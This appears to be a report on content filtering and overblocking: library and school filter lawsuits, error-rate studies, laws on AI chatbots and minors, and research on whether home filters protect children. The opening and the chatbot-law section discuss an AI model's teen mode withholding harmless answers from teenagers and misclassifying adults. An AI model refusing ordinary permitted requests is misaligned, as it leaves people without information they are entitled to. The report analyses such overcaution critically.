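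Reporters discovered from Rockwood's log, which named the site, that it had blocked the Trevor Project. OpenAI couldn't publish teenagers' conversations without seriously breaching their privacy, but reviewers could read a random sample of ordinary conversations in teen mode, and OpenAI could publish how often the assistant withheld something harmless on each topic. It could also report how many accounts age prediction had moved into teen mode and how many of their owners later proved to be adults. The second count would be a minimum for the number of adults misclassified, since some never verify their age.

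## What the library and school filtering lawsuits established

Lawsuits can force disclosure from private companies, which public records laws don't cover. Before the 2002 trial over CIPA, lawyers questioned three filter vendors under oath. At the trial, each side cross-examined the other's researchers about how they had counted errors, a hostile scrutiny that few studies of filters have faced.

### The studies in the CIPA trial

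Four people had tried to measure how often filters made mistakes, and Becker found flaws in all four attempts. He gave little weight to two of them because the researchers had not chosen websites at random, and their samples did not necessarily resemble what library users look at. Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the plaintiffs, used 200 pages and sites, including those of organisations that had opposed earlier internet laws in court. Chris Lemmons, the government's witness from a testing laboratory, searched Google for explicit phrases to find sites that a filter should block, and for terms such as "safe sex" to find sites that it might block by mistake.

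The government's other expert, Cory Finnell, was a consultant who had spent more than a year building a reporting tool for N2H2, one of the filter vendors. He used logs from three public libraries that already had filters. He and three helpers, two of them temporary workers, compared each blocked site with the vendor's definition of the category that had triggered the block.

| Library and filter | Period of the log | Blocked sites classified | Wrongly blocked | Error rate (95% confidence interval) |
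|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Washington (Cyber Patrol) | August 2001 | 836 | 53 | 6.34% (4.69–7.99%) |
| Westerville, Ohio (Websense) | 1–3 October 2001 | 185 | 27 | 14.59% (9.51–19.68%) |
| Greenville, South Carolina (N2H2) | 2–15 August 2001 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.41% (4.33–6.55%) |

Between 1 in 18 and 1 in 7 of the blocked sites were blocked by mistake under the vendors' definitions. Becker accepted these figures only as minimums. Library users knew the filter was on and may have stayed away from borderline sites, where mistakes are most likely. Finnell had not saved copies of the pages, so nobody could check his team's judgments. When the plaintiffs' lawyers showed him several sites he had counted as rightly blocked, he admitted they contained only harmless material and said they must have changed since his review. The vendors' definitions were also far broader than CIPA's rule for adults.

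Another of Becker's objections is weaker. Finnell counted each site once, however many times people had requested it, which reduced 2,812 blocked requests in Tacoma to 895 sites, 59 of which he couldn't open. Becker argued that this understates how often the filter wrongly blocked requests. It does understate the number of wrongly blocked requests, but not necessarily the error rate. If people requested pornographic sites repeatedly and harmless ones only once, counting every request would lower the rate.

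This may have happened in the study by David Biek, the head librarian at Tacoma's main branch. He drew a random sample of 786 from the 3,733 blocks in October 2000, so a page that people requested often was more likely to be included. He estimated that 2 percent of the blocks were mistakes under Cyber Patrol's definitions and 4 percent under the library's own policy. Finnell's figure of 6.34 percent came from the same library, with the same filter blocking the same categories. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but Biek had kept neither his raw data nor copies of the pages, so nobody could find out what else caused it.

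Finnell also sampled the sites that people had opened. He judged that the filter should have blocked one of 159 in Westerville and three of 254 in Greenville. Becker rejected the resulting underblocking rates of about 1 percent, mainly because Finnell had used the wrong denominator. The trial therefore produced no reliable estimate of how much pornography the filters missed in libraries.

### Edelman's list of blocked pages

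The plaintiffs wanted to show that filters wrongly blocked a very large number of pages, regardless of the error rate. Benjamin Edelman, then a Harvard student, collected more than 500,000 web addresses, starting with sections of Yahoo's directory, such as Government, that had nothing to do with sex. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked him to include some sites and leave out others. Between February and October 2001, he ran the list through four filters, set to block only sexual categories, and saved copies of the blocked pages.

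Of these, 6,777 were blocked by at least one of the four filters, including the sites of a Christian orphanage in Honduras, a candidate for the California State Assembly and a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta. All four filters blocked a site about bad breath. Becker found no neat pattern in the list and often couldn't tell why a filter had blocked a page.

The 6,777 pages were at most 1.4 percent of those tested, but that isn't an error rate for any one filter, because a page made the list if at least one filter blocked it. The addresses also weren't a random sample of the web. Search engines could index about two billion pages, some 4,000 times as many as Edelman had tested, and Becker concluded from the list that each filter wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages.

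Pages in Yahoo's Government section could still contain something explicit, so someone had to review them. Joseph Janes, who taught library science at the University of Washington, randomly sampled 859 pages from the list. He recruited 16 reviewers, mostly current or former students, to decide whether a librarian would refer a library user to each page. One reviewer couldn't finish, and the sample shrank to 699. The reviewers judged 474 pages (67.8 percent) suitable for a library and 165 (23.6 percent) of no value to one. They couldn't find the other 60.

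The government objected that the procedure favoured a finding of overblocking, and Becker thought some of its criticisms were valid. If both first-round reviewers voted yes, the page counted as suitable. A single no vote sent it to a more experienced reviewer, who could still approve it. Janes's question also differed from whether the filter had made a mistake, because a worthless page is overblocked if it has nothing sexual on it, and a page that a librarian would recommend may contain nudity. Even after allowing for these problems, Becker was confident that filters had wrongly blocked at least a few thousand of Edelman's pages, whether he judged them by CIPA's definitions, the vendors' categories or Janes's standard.

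Edelman published his results in October 2001 and tested the pages again in February and March 2002. Websense still blocked 76 percent of the pages it had blocked before and N2H2 55 percent, but Cyber Patrol only 7 percent. Edelman's records showed that an employee of Cyber Patrol's maker had visited his site, and Becker treated the unblocking as an admission that the blocks had been wrong. He then applied Cyber Patrol's 93 percent unblocking rate to the whole list and arrived at 6,302 errors, which is too many unless Cyber Patrol had originally blocked every page on the list. The second test is better evidence of how slowly Websense and N2H2 corrected published mistakes.

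The evidence of benefits was thinner. Becker accepted that filters were a relatively effective way to keep pornography off library screens, and that some children were looking for it. Users aged 11 to 15 triggered 41 percent of the blocks in Tacoma's libraries in 2000. Greenville's library board turned to a filter after privacy screens and then staff supervision failed to solve the problem. But none of the government's libraries had kept systematic records of misconduct before and after installing a filter, and nobody had measured whether filters worked better than the alternatives.

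### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

CIPA lets librarians disable a filter "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes", and the case came to depend on how well that exception worked. Libraries that take the E-rate discount can disable the filter only for adults, while those that take only a separate federal library grant can also disable it for minors. Staff at either kind of library can unblock a single page that the filter blocked by mistake.

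Few patrons asked libraries to unblock sites. The library in Fulton County received about six requests a year, Westerville's had received fewer than ten since 1999, and Greenville's had received 28 since August 2000. Becker took these low numbers as a sign that people were reluctant to ask, rather than that the filters rarely made mistakes. Finnell's study supports him, since it found 87 wrongly blocked sites in only two weeks of Greenville's logs. Some people probably didn't want the page enough to bother. But Emmalyn Rood testified that as a young teenager she would have been unwilling to ask a librarian to disable the filter to let her read about gay and lesbian issues. Mark Brown, who had researched his mother's breast cancer at a library, said he would have been too embarrassed to ask.

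Tacoma accepted anonymous requests by email, which spared users the embarrassment but not the delay. Staff tried to answer within 24 hours but sometimes took several days, even though the user might have read the page for only a minute. Becker and the two other judges held that a library violates the First Amendment if it makes people ask permission to see lawful material blocked because of its content.

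In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three, without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist (2003), in *United States v. American Library Association*, wrote for four of the six. He treated filtering as a decision about what belongs in a library's collection, much like a decision not to stock pornographic magazines. He considered any worry about overblocking "dispelled by the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled". He added that the Constitution doesn't guarantee anyone the right to get information at a public library without the risk of embarrassment.

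The other two justices in the majority relied even more on unblocking. Anthony Kennedy wrote that if a librarian will unblock a page or disable the filter for an adult without significant delay, "there is little to this case". The government's lawyer had assured the Court that librarians could do this, and Kennedy left room for a new lawsuit if some library could not. Stephen Breyer thought the law's harm to speech was not out of proportion to its benefits, because asking a librarian to open a page was no more of a burden than requesting a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan, and because no one had proposed a clearly better way to protect children.

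Dissenting from Rehnquist, John Paul Stevens argued that people can't tell whether a blocked page is worth asking for, because they don't know what is on it. He compared the filter to a law that made libraries keep many of their books in unmarked, locked rooms. He also thought that underblocking would give parents a false sense of security. David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, pointed out that CIPA says librarians "may" disable the filter but doesn't require them to, and that the federal agency in charge had declined to say when they should.

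The disagreement was almost entirely about adults. Souter would have upheld the law if it had affected only children's rights, and he didn't think a child's awkwardness about asking to have a site unblocked mattered to the constitutional question. As a result, the Court never had to decide whether unblocking works for a 14-year-old.

### Bradburn: a library that kept its filter on

The North Central Regional Library, which serves five largely rural counties in Washington State, tested how much unblocking the Constitution requires by refusing to disable its filter for adults. Staff would unblock a harmless page that the filter had miscategorized, but they would not unblock a page that belonged in a blocked category, even for an adult who could legally view it.

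The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, sued the library in 2006 on behalf of three library users and a gun-rights organisation. One user was a student researching tobacco use, another was a photographer looking for art galleries and health information, and the third couldn't reach his own blog on MySpace. The filter had also blocked the gun-rights group's magazine, *Women and Guns*. The library didn't defend that block, and said nobody had reported it before the lawsuit.

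The library had practical reasons for its policy, since an unfiltered screen would have been hard to keep out of children's sight. Twenty of its 28 branches had only one librarian, and only one branch had a wall or partition around the children's section. In 14 school districts, the local branch effectively served as the school library.

The first question in the case was whether the filter violated the state constitution, which sometimes protects speech more strongly than the First Amendment does. In *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist*, Chief Justice Madsen (2010) followed Rehnquist in treating the filter as a decision about the library's collection, and found for the library. The vote was 6–3, according to *Ruling* (2010), a report in the American Library Association's magazine, *American Libraries*. In April 2012 a federal court in Spokane agreed that unblocking particular pages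 for adults was enough, as the ACLU of Washington's *A FAQ on Library Filtering Policies in Washington State* (2012) explains.

This was a much weaker safeguard than the one Kennedy had described, which let adults have the filter turned off. Adults in North Central's libraries could only have the filter's mistakes corrected, and the library decided what counted as a mistake.

The lawsuit still reduced blocking. The library had blocked more than 25 categories, including alcohol, dating and tobacco. According to the ACLU of Washington, starting in 2007 it blocked only sexually explicit sites, sites that promoted illegal activities and threats to its computers, which was partly why the group didn't appeal. Madsen gives a somewhat longer list of what remained blocked, including gambling, web chat and image searches.

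### Camdenton: unblocking requests at a school

The Camdenton school district in Missouri is a better test of unblocking for children because people there often asked for sites to be unblocked. In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (W.D. Mo. 2012), Judge Nanette Laughrey found that the district had received about 2,000 requests in five or six years and had granted around 80 percent of them. Staff answered within 24 hours. A request form appeared whenever the filter blocked a page, which may be why Camdenton received hundreds of requests a year while Fulton County's library received six.

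An approval rate of 80 percent reflects well on the staff, but it also means the district itself decided about 1,600 times that the filter had blocked a page that should have been open. The rate doesn't measure how often the filter is wrong, because people seldom ask a school to unblock pages that were correctly blocked, such as pornography.

The district used a free list called URL Blacklist, whose creator worked under the pseudonym "Dr. Guardian." The court traced the list's "sexuality" category to DMOZ, a directory of good informational websites compiled by volunteers. DMOZ had one section for sexuality and a separate one for gay, lesbian and bisexual topics, with subsections on law, history and religion. More than 99 percent of the sites in each section also appeared in URL Blacklist's "sexuality" category. They ended up together because somebody had merged the two lists, not because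 a classifier had misread the pages.

As a result, Camdenton's filter blocked at least 41 websites that supported LGBTQ people. The plaintiffs tested the same sites on five other school filters, and none blocked any of them. URL Blacklist generally put sites hostile to LGBTQ people in its "religion" category, which Camdenton left open. It put the site of Evangelicals Concerned, a religious group supportive of LGBTQ people, under "sexuality".

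The filter also often failed to block sexually explicit sites, which was its main purpose. In a test on 500 such sites, it missed 30 percent, while a rival product, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2 percent. David Hinkle, who developed CIPAFilter, provided this evidence, so it wasn't independent. But the gap is very large, and the court's opinion mentions no competing figures from the district. Camdenton could have reduced both kinds of error by buying a better filter, whereas making the same filter stricter or looser would have reduced one kind and increased the other.

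### The district's defence

Camdenton denied discriminating against anyone's views. It said that it used the filter to comply with CIPA, that its staff kept their own lists of sites to allow or block, and that some supportive sites were already accessible. After two letters from the ACLU, it had unblocked the four sites that the letters named. It also argued that nobody had shown that a student had tried to reach the plaintiffs' websites, and that turning off the "sexuality" category would expose children to pornography.

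The district relied mainly on its unblocking procedure, a form that any student could use. The network administrator testified that a student could enter a dog's name as the username. Laughrey wasn't persuaded that this made requests anonymous. The form told students to enter their school username and gave "jdoe for John Doe" as an example. Students who didn't log in with a school ID got the strictest filter, meant for kindergartners, and the school could trace the requests of those who did log in.

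A student who sued under the name Jane Doe said she was afraid a request would draw attention to her and lead to more taunting. That fear was enough to stop her asking, whether or not the school would really have exposed her. For the same reason, the 2,000 requests aren't enough to judge how well the procedure worked. They came from people who were willing to ask, probably mostly about games, videos and homework, and they leave out the students with the most to lose from asking.

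Laughrey also found that the district had intended to discriminate. It had kept the filter after the ACLU's warnings, and a school board member had expressed concern about students reading websites that say "it's okay to be gay". This finding is easier to dispute than the ones about the software, because a district might also keep a free product out of habit or to save money. Laughrey was deciding only whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, so her findings would not have bound a later trial. She gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as then configured.

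She limited her ruling, suggesting that a district that blocked everything about LGBTQ issues, for and against, would face the more lenient test that Rehnquist had applied to libraries. Camdenton lost because its filter blocked only one side. The law therefore gives students more protection against a biased filter than against one that blocks too much. But it hasn't ended biased filtering. More than a decade later, Rockwood, another Missouri district, was blocking supportive sites and leaving hostile ones open.

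### When filters were the milder option

In a separate series of cases, the ACLU argued in favour of filters. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to show material "harmful to minors" unless they checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card. The courts had to decide whether Congress could protect children in a way that restricted adults less, and filters on home computers were the obvious alternative.

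The Supreme Court kept the Child Online Protection Act on hold in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* in 2004, by five votes to four. Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that a filter limits what one household receives and leaves everyone else free to publish and read. It can also block foreign websites, which an American criminal law can't easily reach. The government hadn't proved that filters were less effective than the law. Kennedy acknowledged that Congress couldn't compel parents to use filters, but said it could encourage them.

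Breyer objected in dissent that filters were already available, so the real choice was between filters alone and filters combined with the law. He added that filters cost money, let some pornography through, blocked some valuable material, and depended on parents who were willing and able to use them.

The case went back for a trial, and in 2007 Judge Lowell Reed struck the law down. He found that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. That is somewhat better than the 87 to 91 percent in the Michigan study five years earlier, though the tests differed. The 95 percent figure measures how filters performed on web pages, so it doesn't address Breyer's point about parents who never install one.

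These rulings are consistent with the criticism of filters in the CIPA trial. The software had much the same faults at home and in libraries, but a parent annoyed by them can turn the filter off, while a library user has to ask an official. The courts also compared filters with different alternatives: supervised, unfiltered access in the CIPA trial, and criminal penalties for publishers in these rulings.

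The argument for filters lost much of its legal force in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Writing for six justices, Clarence Thomas held that adults have no right to avoid such a check and that the burden on them was only incidental. Texas therefore didn't have to show that age verification was the least restrictive way to protect children. Elena Kagan and two other justices would have required the state to show this. Under the majority's test, a state may require age checks even where filters might protect children with less interference, so the majority didn't need to find that filters had failed.

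The decision concerned sexual material, which states have long been able to keep from minors. A law that stopped a chatbot from discussing violence or dieting with teenagers would raise a different question. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because it found that states have no general power to restrict the ideas children encounter. Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide.

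### Laws on AI chatbots and minors

California was among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. Its SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

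A second Californian law, AB 1043, as signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, starting in 2027, and to tell apps which of four brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that month. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a complete ban on minors' use, which is an overblocking objection applied to whole products.

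Two bills introduced in the US Senate in autumn 2025 would go further. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify every user's age. The CHAT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, and would make companies tell parents about any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. Reporting every such conversation would catch more real crises than ChatGPT's alerts, which staff review first, but would also send parents many more false alarms.

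Other countries have mostly extended laws written for websites:

- In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they create, and requires strong age checks for AI tools that produce pornography. In February 2026 the government said that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.
- The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. It also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't prescribe a teen mode or parental controls.
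- Australia's industry codes have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026. They require companies to use age assurance to keep children away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

None of these measures requires companies to count the harmless answers they withhold from teenagers. SB 243 comes closest to requiring data on errors. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. But that count doesn't separate users in danger from users who had asked about something else, so a high figure could reflect many unnecessary referrals.

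Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to providing an appeal. It requires the services it covers to accept complaints from people who can't reach content because an age check got their age wrong. This could help an adult mistaken for a teenager, but not a 15-year-old whose age the company got right and who received an evasive answer about contraception.

### Why the Constitution binds a school but not OpenAI

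An American teenager in that position couldn't rely on the library cases either, because the First Amendment restrains only government. Becker could apply it to public libraries because state and local governments fund and control them, and Laughrey could apply it to Camdenton because a public school district is part of the state. OpenAI is a private company, so it can make teen mode as cautious as it likes without justifying the settings to a judge under the First Amendment. So can a parent who wants to block more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, one parent at a Camdenton meeting defended the school's filter on similar grounds, arguing that parents may allow such material at home but anyone who allows it elsewhere takes over the parents' decision.

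The Constitution applies again when a government chooses what to restrict. Companies and users could challenge a statute that ordered chatbots to withhold a subject from minors. Students could also sue a public school that gave them an assistant configured to discourage supportive answers about being gay but allow hostile ones. The Camdenton ruling would help their argument, though other courts needn't follow it because it came from a trial court. Proving the bias would take more work than it did in 2012, when the Camdenton plaintiffs could compare URL Blacklist's categories with a public directory. Students would have to ask the assistant many questions and compare its answers.

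## Household surveys and a randomised trial: do filters protect children?

Judge Reed found in 2007 that filters block about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. Parents want to know whether a filter at home reduces how much of this material their child sees, which that figure doesn't measure. A child may still see it on a phone or a friend's computer, or on a few pages that the filter misses. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of filters by asking parents whether they use one and asking their children what they have seen. Their results range from a fairly large protective effect to none.

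### The American survey of 2005

The most encouraging results come from a telephone survey of 1,500 American internet users aged 10 to 17. Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2007), in *Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample*, reported that 42 percent had seen online pornography in the past year. Two-thirds of those had seen only pornography they didn't want to see. They came across it mainly through search results, mistyped addresses, links, pop-up advertisements and spam.

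The interviewers asked each child whether the computer they used most had software that filtered, blocked or monitored their internet use, apart from pop-up and spam blockers. About half said yes. After adjusting for age, sex, file-sharing and dozens of other characteristics, Wolak and colleagues found that these children had 0.6 times the odds of unwanted exposure that other children had, and the same ratio for deliberate viewing. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of 0.6 would lower a 30 percent risk to about 20 percent.

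The difference was smaller before these adjustments. The published percentages imply that about 39 percent of children with a filter had seen pornography, compared with about 45 percent of those without one, and this unadjusted difference was just short of statistical significance. The stronger finding therefore depends on the study having adjusted for the right variables.

In the same survey, children whose parents had talked to them about pornography were more likely to have seen it unwillingly (odds ratio 1.4). Wolak and colleagues suggested that many of these talks took place after the child had seen something. Parents may also install filters after a child has seen pornography, which would make filters look less effective than they are.

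*Associations between blocking, monitoring, and filtering software on the home computer* (Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2009) analysed 800 households from the same survey, so it doesn't independently confirm the first study. It found unwanted exposure among 43 percent of children in homes with no preventive software, 32 percent in homes with only pop-up or spam blockers, and 25 percent in homes with software that filtered, blocked or monitored. Homes with only the simpler tools therefore had a rate 11 points lower than homes with none, compared with 18 points lower for homes with the fuller software. That makes sense for 2005, when pop-ups and spam were common sources of pornography, but children now come across it in other ways.

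The association held for children up to 15 but not for those aged 16 and 17. Ybarra and colleagues advised parents of younger children to consider a filter, but described their evidence as far from conclusive. In an earlier American survey, Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2003) found that filters were associated with a modest reduction in unwanted exposure, but found no reduction associated with various kinds of parental supervision.

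### The British study of 2015 data

Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute published two studies that cast doubt on these results. The smaller one, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), used interviews with 515 British 12- to 15-year-olds and their parents. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had commissioned the interviews in 2015. The parents said whether they used the household filter their internet provider offered, and the children said which of seven bad experiences had happened to them online in the past year.

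Among families who gave usable answers, 38 of 264 teenagers without a filter (14 percent) reported at least one bad experience, compared with 24 of 108 with a filter (22 percent). Parents would hope for the opposite, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Web filters aren't designed to prevent five of the seven experiences: impersonation, a stolen password, fraud, contact from a stranger, and pressure to send photos or personal information. Only ten teenagers in the comparison had seen sexual material that made them uncomfortable, five with a filter and five without, which is far too few to show whether filters reduce such exposure.

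Przybylski and Nash nevertheless wrote that they had found convincing evidence that filters were not effective. They also ran a Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The result for having any bad experience was equivocal by their own threshold. The study does not support the claim that home filters prevent bad online experiences in general, but it can't rule out a useful effect on exposure to pornography.

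### Fifteen households for each child spared

The second paper, Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), examined exposure to the material filters are meant to block. It began with 13,176 pairs of parents and children from a 2010 survey covering 24 European countries and Turkey. The children, aged 11 to 16, reported in a confidential questionnaire whether they had seen online images of nudity, "private parts", people having sex, or violent sex in the past year.

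About 23 percent of children in homes without a filter had seen at least one of these, compared with 16 percent in homes with one. Przybylski and Nash used this gap to calculate the "number needed to filter", which is how many households must use a filter for one more child to avoid exposure. They adapted the measure from medicine, where doctors calculate how many patients must take a treatment for one more to benefit.

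number needed to filter = 1 ÷ (share exposed without a filter − share exposed with a filter)

= 1 ÷ (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15

Allowing for the margin of error, between 12 and 20 families would need filters to spare one child from seeing sexual material. Among 15 families with filters, about two or three children would see it anyway, one would be spared, and the other eleven or twelve wouldn't have seen any even without a filter. This assumes that filters caused the whole difference between families with and without them, which is unlikely.

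Age probably explains much of the gap. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds (29 percent compared with 15 percent), and 7.5 percent of the younger children had seen sexual material, compared with 35 percent of the older ones. The published comparison doesn't adjust for age. If filters did nothing and the survey had equal numbers of children at each age, age alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, almost half of the one observed. If filters caused the rest, one child would be spared exposure for every 25 to 30 households that used them.

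Przybylski and Nash followed a convention for medical treatments and regarded a number needed to treat below 10 as practically significant. The European result did not meet that threshold, but the raw figures from Ybarra and colleagues would. The gap between 43 and 25 percent gives a number of about 6, although part of that gap may come from pop-up and spam blockers, which the comparison homes lacked.

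The threshold is hard to apply fairly because the result depends on how common exposure is. Only 7.5 percent of the European 11-year-olds had seen sexual material, so even a filter that prevented every case would have to be installed in about 13 households to spare one child. A perfect filter would therefore miss the threshold at that age, although a mediocre one might meet it among 16-year-olds. A suitable threshold also depends on the filter's drawbacks. Filtering 15 households to spare one child might be worthwhile if the filter is free and rarely blocks anything useful, but might not be if it regularly interferes with homework.

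### The British test of 2018

Przybylski and Nash then tested the finding on 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose whichever comparison gave the most interesting result. By then, British internet providers were switching filters on by default for new customers, and filtering extended to phones, which gave reason to expect a larger effect than in 2010.

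Researchers found no overall effect from home filters. Thirty-nine percent of teenagers had seen sexual material online in the previous six months, whether or not they had a filter at home.

| Material seen online | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Households per child spared | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 17 | 36% | 32% |
| "Private parts" | 12% | 8% | 26 | 26% | 26% |
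| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 77 | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 15 | 39% | 39% |

The only statistically significant difference in Britain was that teenagers in homes with filters were about twice as likely to have seen violent pornography. This is one additional exposed teenager for every 15 households with a filter, with a margin of error from 9 to 37. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the five comparisons, but it is hard to see how a filter would cause a teenager to see violent pornography. More plausibly, some parents turned on a filter after finding out what their child had been watching, or families with filters differed in some other way.

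Przybylski and Nash concluded that filters were "entirely ineffective", but their data don't support a claim that strong. With about 940 usable answers, the margin of error on the overall comparison is roughly 6 percentage points either way. The data therefore rule out the 10-point reduction they were looking for and make a reduction as large as the European gap unlikely. They don't rule out a reduction of 3 or 4 points, about the size of the European gap after allowing for age.

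They also questioned whether compulsory filtering in schools was still worth the money, although neither study examined schools. A school usually controls both the device and the network, whereas a home filter may cover only part of what a teenager uses.

### Why household surveys can mislead

Parents choose whether to install a filter, and this can bias the comparison in either direction. Cautious parents may also keep the computer in the living room and limit its use, and these precautions make the filter look more effective than it is. Other parents install a filter because their child has already seen unsuitable material or seems likely to look for it, which makes the filter look useless or harmful. Both happen, and no one knows which has the larger effect.

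Timing makes the second problem worse. These surveys asked about exposure over the past six or twelve months but about filters at the time of the interview. If a boy found pornography in March and his parents installed a filter in May, a survey in June would record an exposed child in a home with a filter. This would count as a failure of the filter even if it had blocked every pornographic page since May.

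Parents can also be wrong about whether they have a filter. In the 2015 interviews, 123 of the 515 didn't know whether they used their provider's filter or hadn't heard of such filters. Once providers turned filters on by default, some parents may have had one without realising it. The 2018 survey asked British parents only about filters from internet and mobile providers, so families who relied on software on the child's laptop could have been counted as having no filter. Mistakes like these make the two groups more alike and tend to hide any effect.

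Some children won't admit in a survey to looking for pornography, and Wolak and colleagues suspected that embarrassed children had described deliberate viewing as accidental. The 2018 questions were also broad enough to count a health website, a music video or a film for adults, which a filter may have had no reason to block.

Surveys that record only whether a child has seen any pornography also understate what filters do. In the Michigan tests, filters on their loosest setting blocked 87 percent of pornographic pages. Suppose a child comes across ten such pages in a year and the filter has an 87 percent chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will open is still 75 percent. The survey would record that child as exposed, although on average the filter would have blocked almost nine of the ten pages. A better survey would measure how often children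 saw such material and how upsetting it was.

Finally, a home filter can't protect a child who is using another device or connection. The American teenagers who went online at friends' homes in 2005 had 1.8 times the odds of having deliberately viewed pornography, compared with those who didn't. Phones have since made it much easier to avoid a home network, and some teenagers know how to turn the filter off. Przybylski and Nash argued, fairly, that if exposure happens outside the home, filtering the home connection is still an ineffective policy. But a parent deciding whether to filter a shared family computer needs to know what happens on that computer, and these surveys don't separate exposure there from exposure elsewhere.

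How children come across harmful material has also changed. Our Safer Schools (2026), a British online safety service, reports that Ofcom found 35 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content while scrolling through their feeds, and only 1 percent had searched for it. A network filter that works by website can block or allow TikTok, but it usually can't remove a single video from the feed.

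### What American parents report

A more recent American survey can't fill the gap because it included only parents who use filters. J.L. Partners polled 1,001 of them in January 2025 for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Tutor (2025) reports in *Parents' Survey* that 17 percent said their child had accidentally seen online pornography while a filter was on, and 15 percent said their child had done so deliberately. Without a comparison group of families who don't use filters, we can't tell whether those figures are high or low.

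The parents may also not have known what their children had seen. Between 16 and 18 percent of them reported accidental exposure in every age group, from children of 4 to 6 up to teenagers of 16 to 18. When researchers ask children directly, reported exposure rises steeply with age, as in the American survey of 2005 and the European survey of 2010. Parents of teenagers were, however, more likely to say they were unsure.

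Half the parents were very confident that their filter stopped their children from seeing things they shouldn't, and another 43 percent were somewhat confident. But only 69 percent said every device their child could use at home had a filter, and the figure was 63 percent for children aged 13 to 15.

### The randomised trial in Chile

In a randomised trial, chance decides which families get help, so worried parents choosing filters doesn't skew the results. *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use* (Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2020) reports a trial with 7,707 parents in Chile. Their children, in seventh and eighth grade, came from poor households, had good school grades, and had received a free computer and a year's internet access from a government programme. Before the trial, the children used the internet for an estimated three hours a day. More than three-quarters of the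 parents thought this was too much or wished they could control it better.

Parents received a text message every week for 14 weeks. Gallego and colleagues randomly divided them into four groups:

- One group received a general message hoping that the child was making good use of the computer.
- One also learned how much data the child had downloaded in a particular week and how that compared with a typical child.
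- One received the general message with an offer of help in setting up the parental controls in Windows 8.
- One received both the data and the offer of help.

Since every parent got a message, any difference between the groups had to come from the message's content and not from the reminder itself. The internet provider recorded each household's use, so the trial didn't depend on what parents or children remembered.

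Telling parents about their child's internet use reduced that use by 6 to 10 percent compared with the general message alone. When Gallego and colleagues combined the two groups that received this information, they estimated a fall of 7 percent, or about seven minutes a day. The reduction continued for weeks after the messages stopped. It was largest among children who used the internet heavily but whose parents hadn't thought there was a problem, which suggests that the messages worked partly by correcting a mistaken belief. Parents who received the information were more than twice as likely to discuss the messages with their child.

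Families who got their message on the same day each week reduced their use more than those who got it on unpredictable days, and the difference was about as large as the effect of the information. Gallego and colleagues had expected unpredictable messages to be more noticeable, but regular ones may have been easier to build into a family routine.

Offering parents help with parental controls had no significant effect on internet use, and the estimates were close to zero. Only about 15 or 16 percent of the parents who received the offer installed the controls with the team's help. All 564 of these parents installed them in January, although the messages continued until April. Some other parents, including some who received no offer, installed controls on their own.

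Because so few families installed the controls, it is hard to judge the software itself. If the controls reduced internet use by 20 percent in the homes that installed them, the average for everyone offered help would fall by only about 3 percent, which would be much harder to detect than the effect of the information. The trial therefore shows that offering help with controls did little for the whole group, but it does not rule out an effect in homes where a parent has set them up. Gallego and colleagues also looked for a drop in use in the days after installation and found none. That comparison is weaker because parents chose when to install the controls and may have done so when use was unusually high.

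The trial also measured internet use only in megabytes. It did not record which sites the children visited, whether they saw pornography or whether anything upset them. A child who can't open one site may spend the same time on another, so a filter could work as intended without changing total use. The seven minutes online that children gave up each day might otherwise have gone to games, homework or anything else. The trial is good evidence that information can change what families do, but it doesn't show whether filters protect children from particular material.

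### How many parents turn controls on

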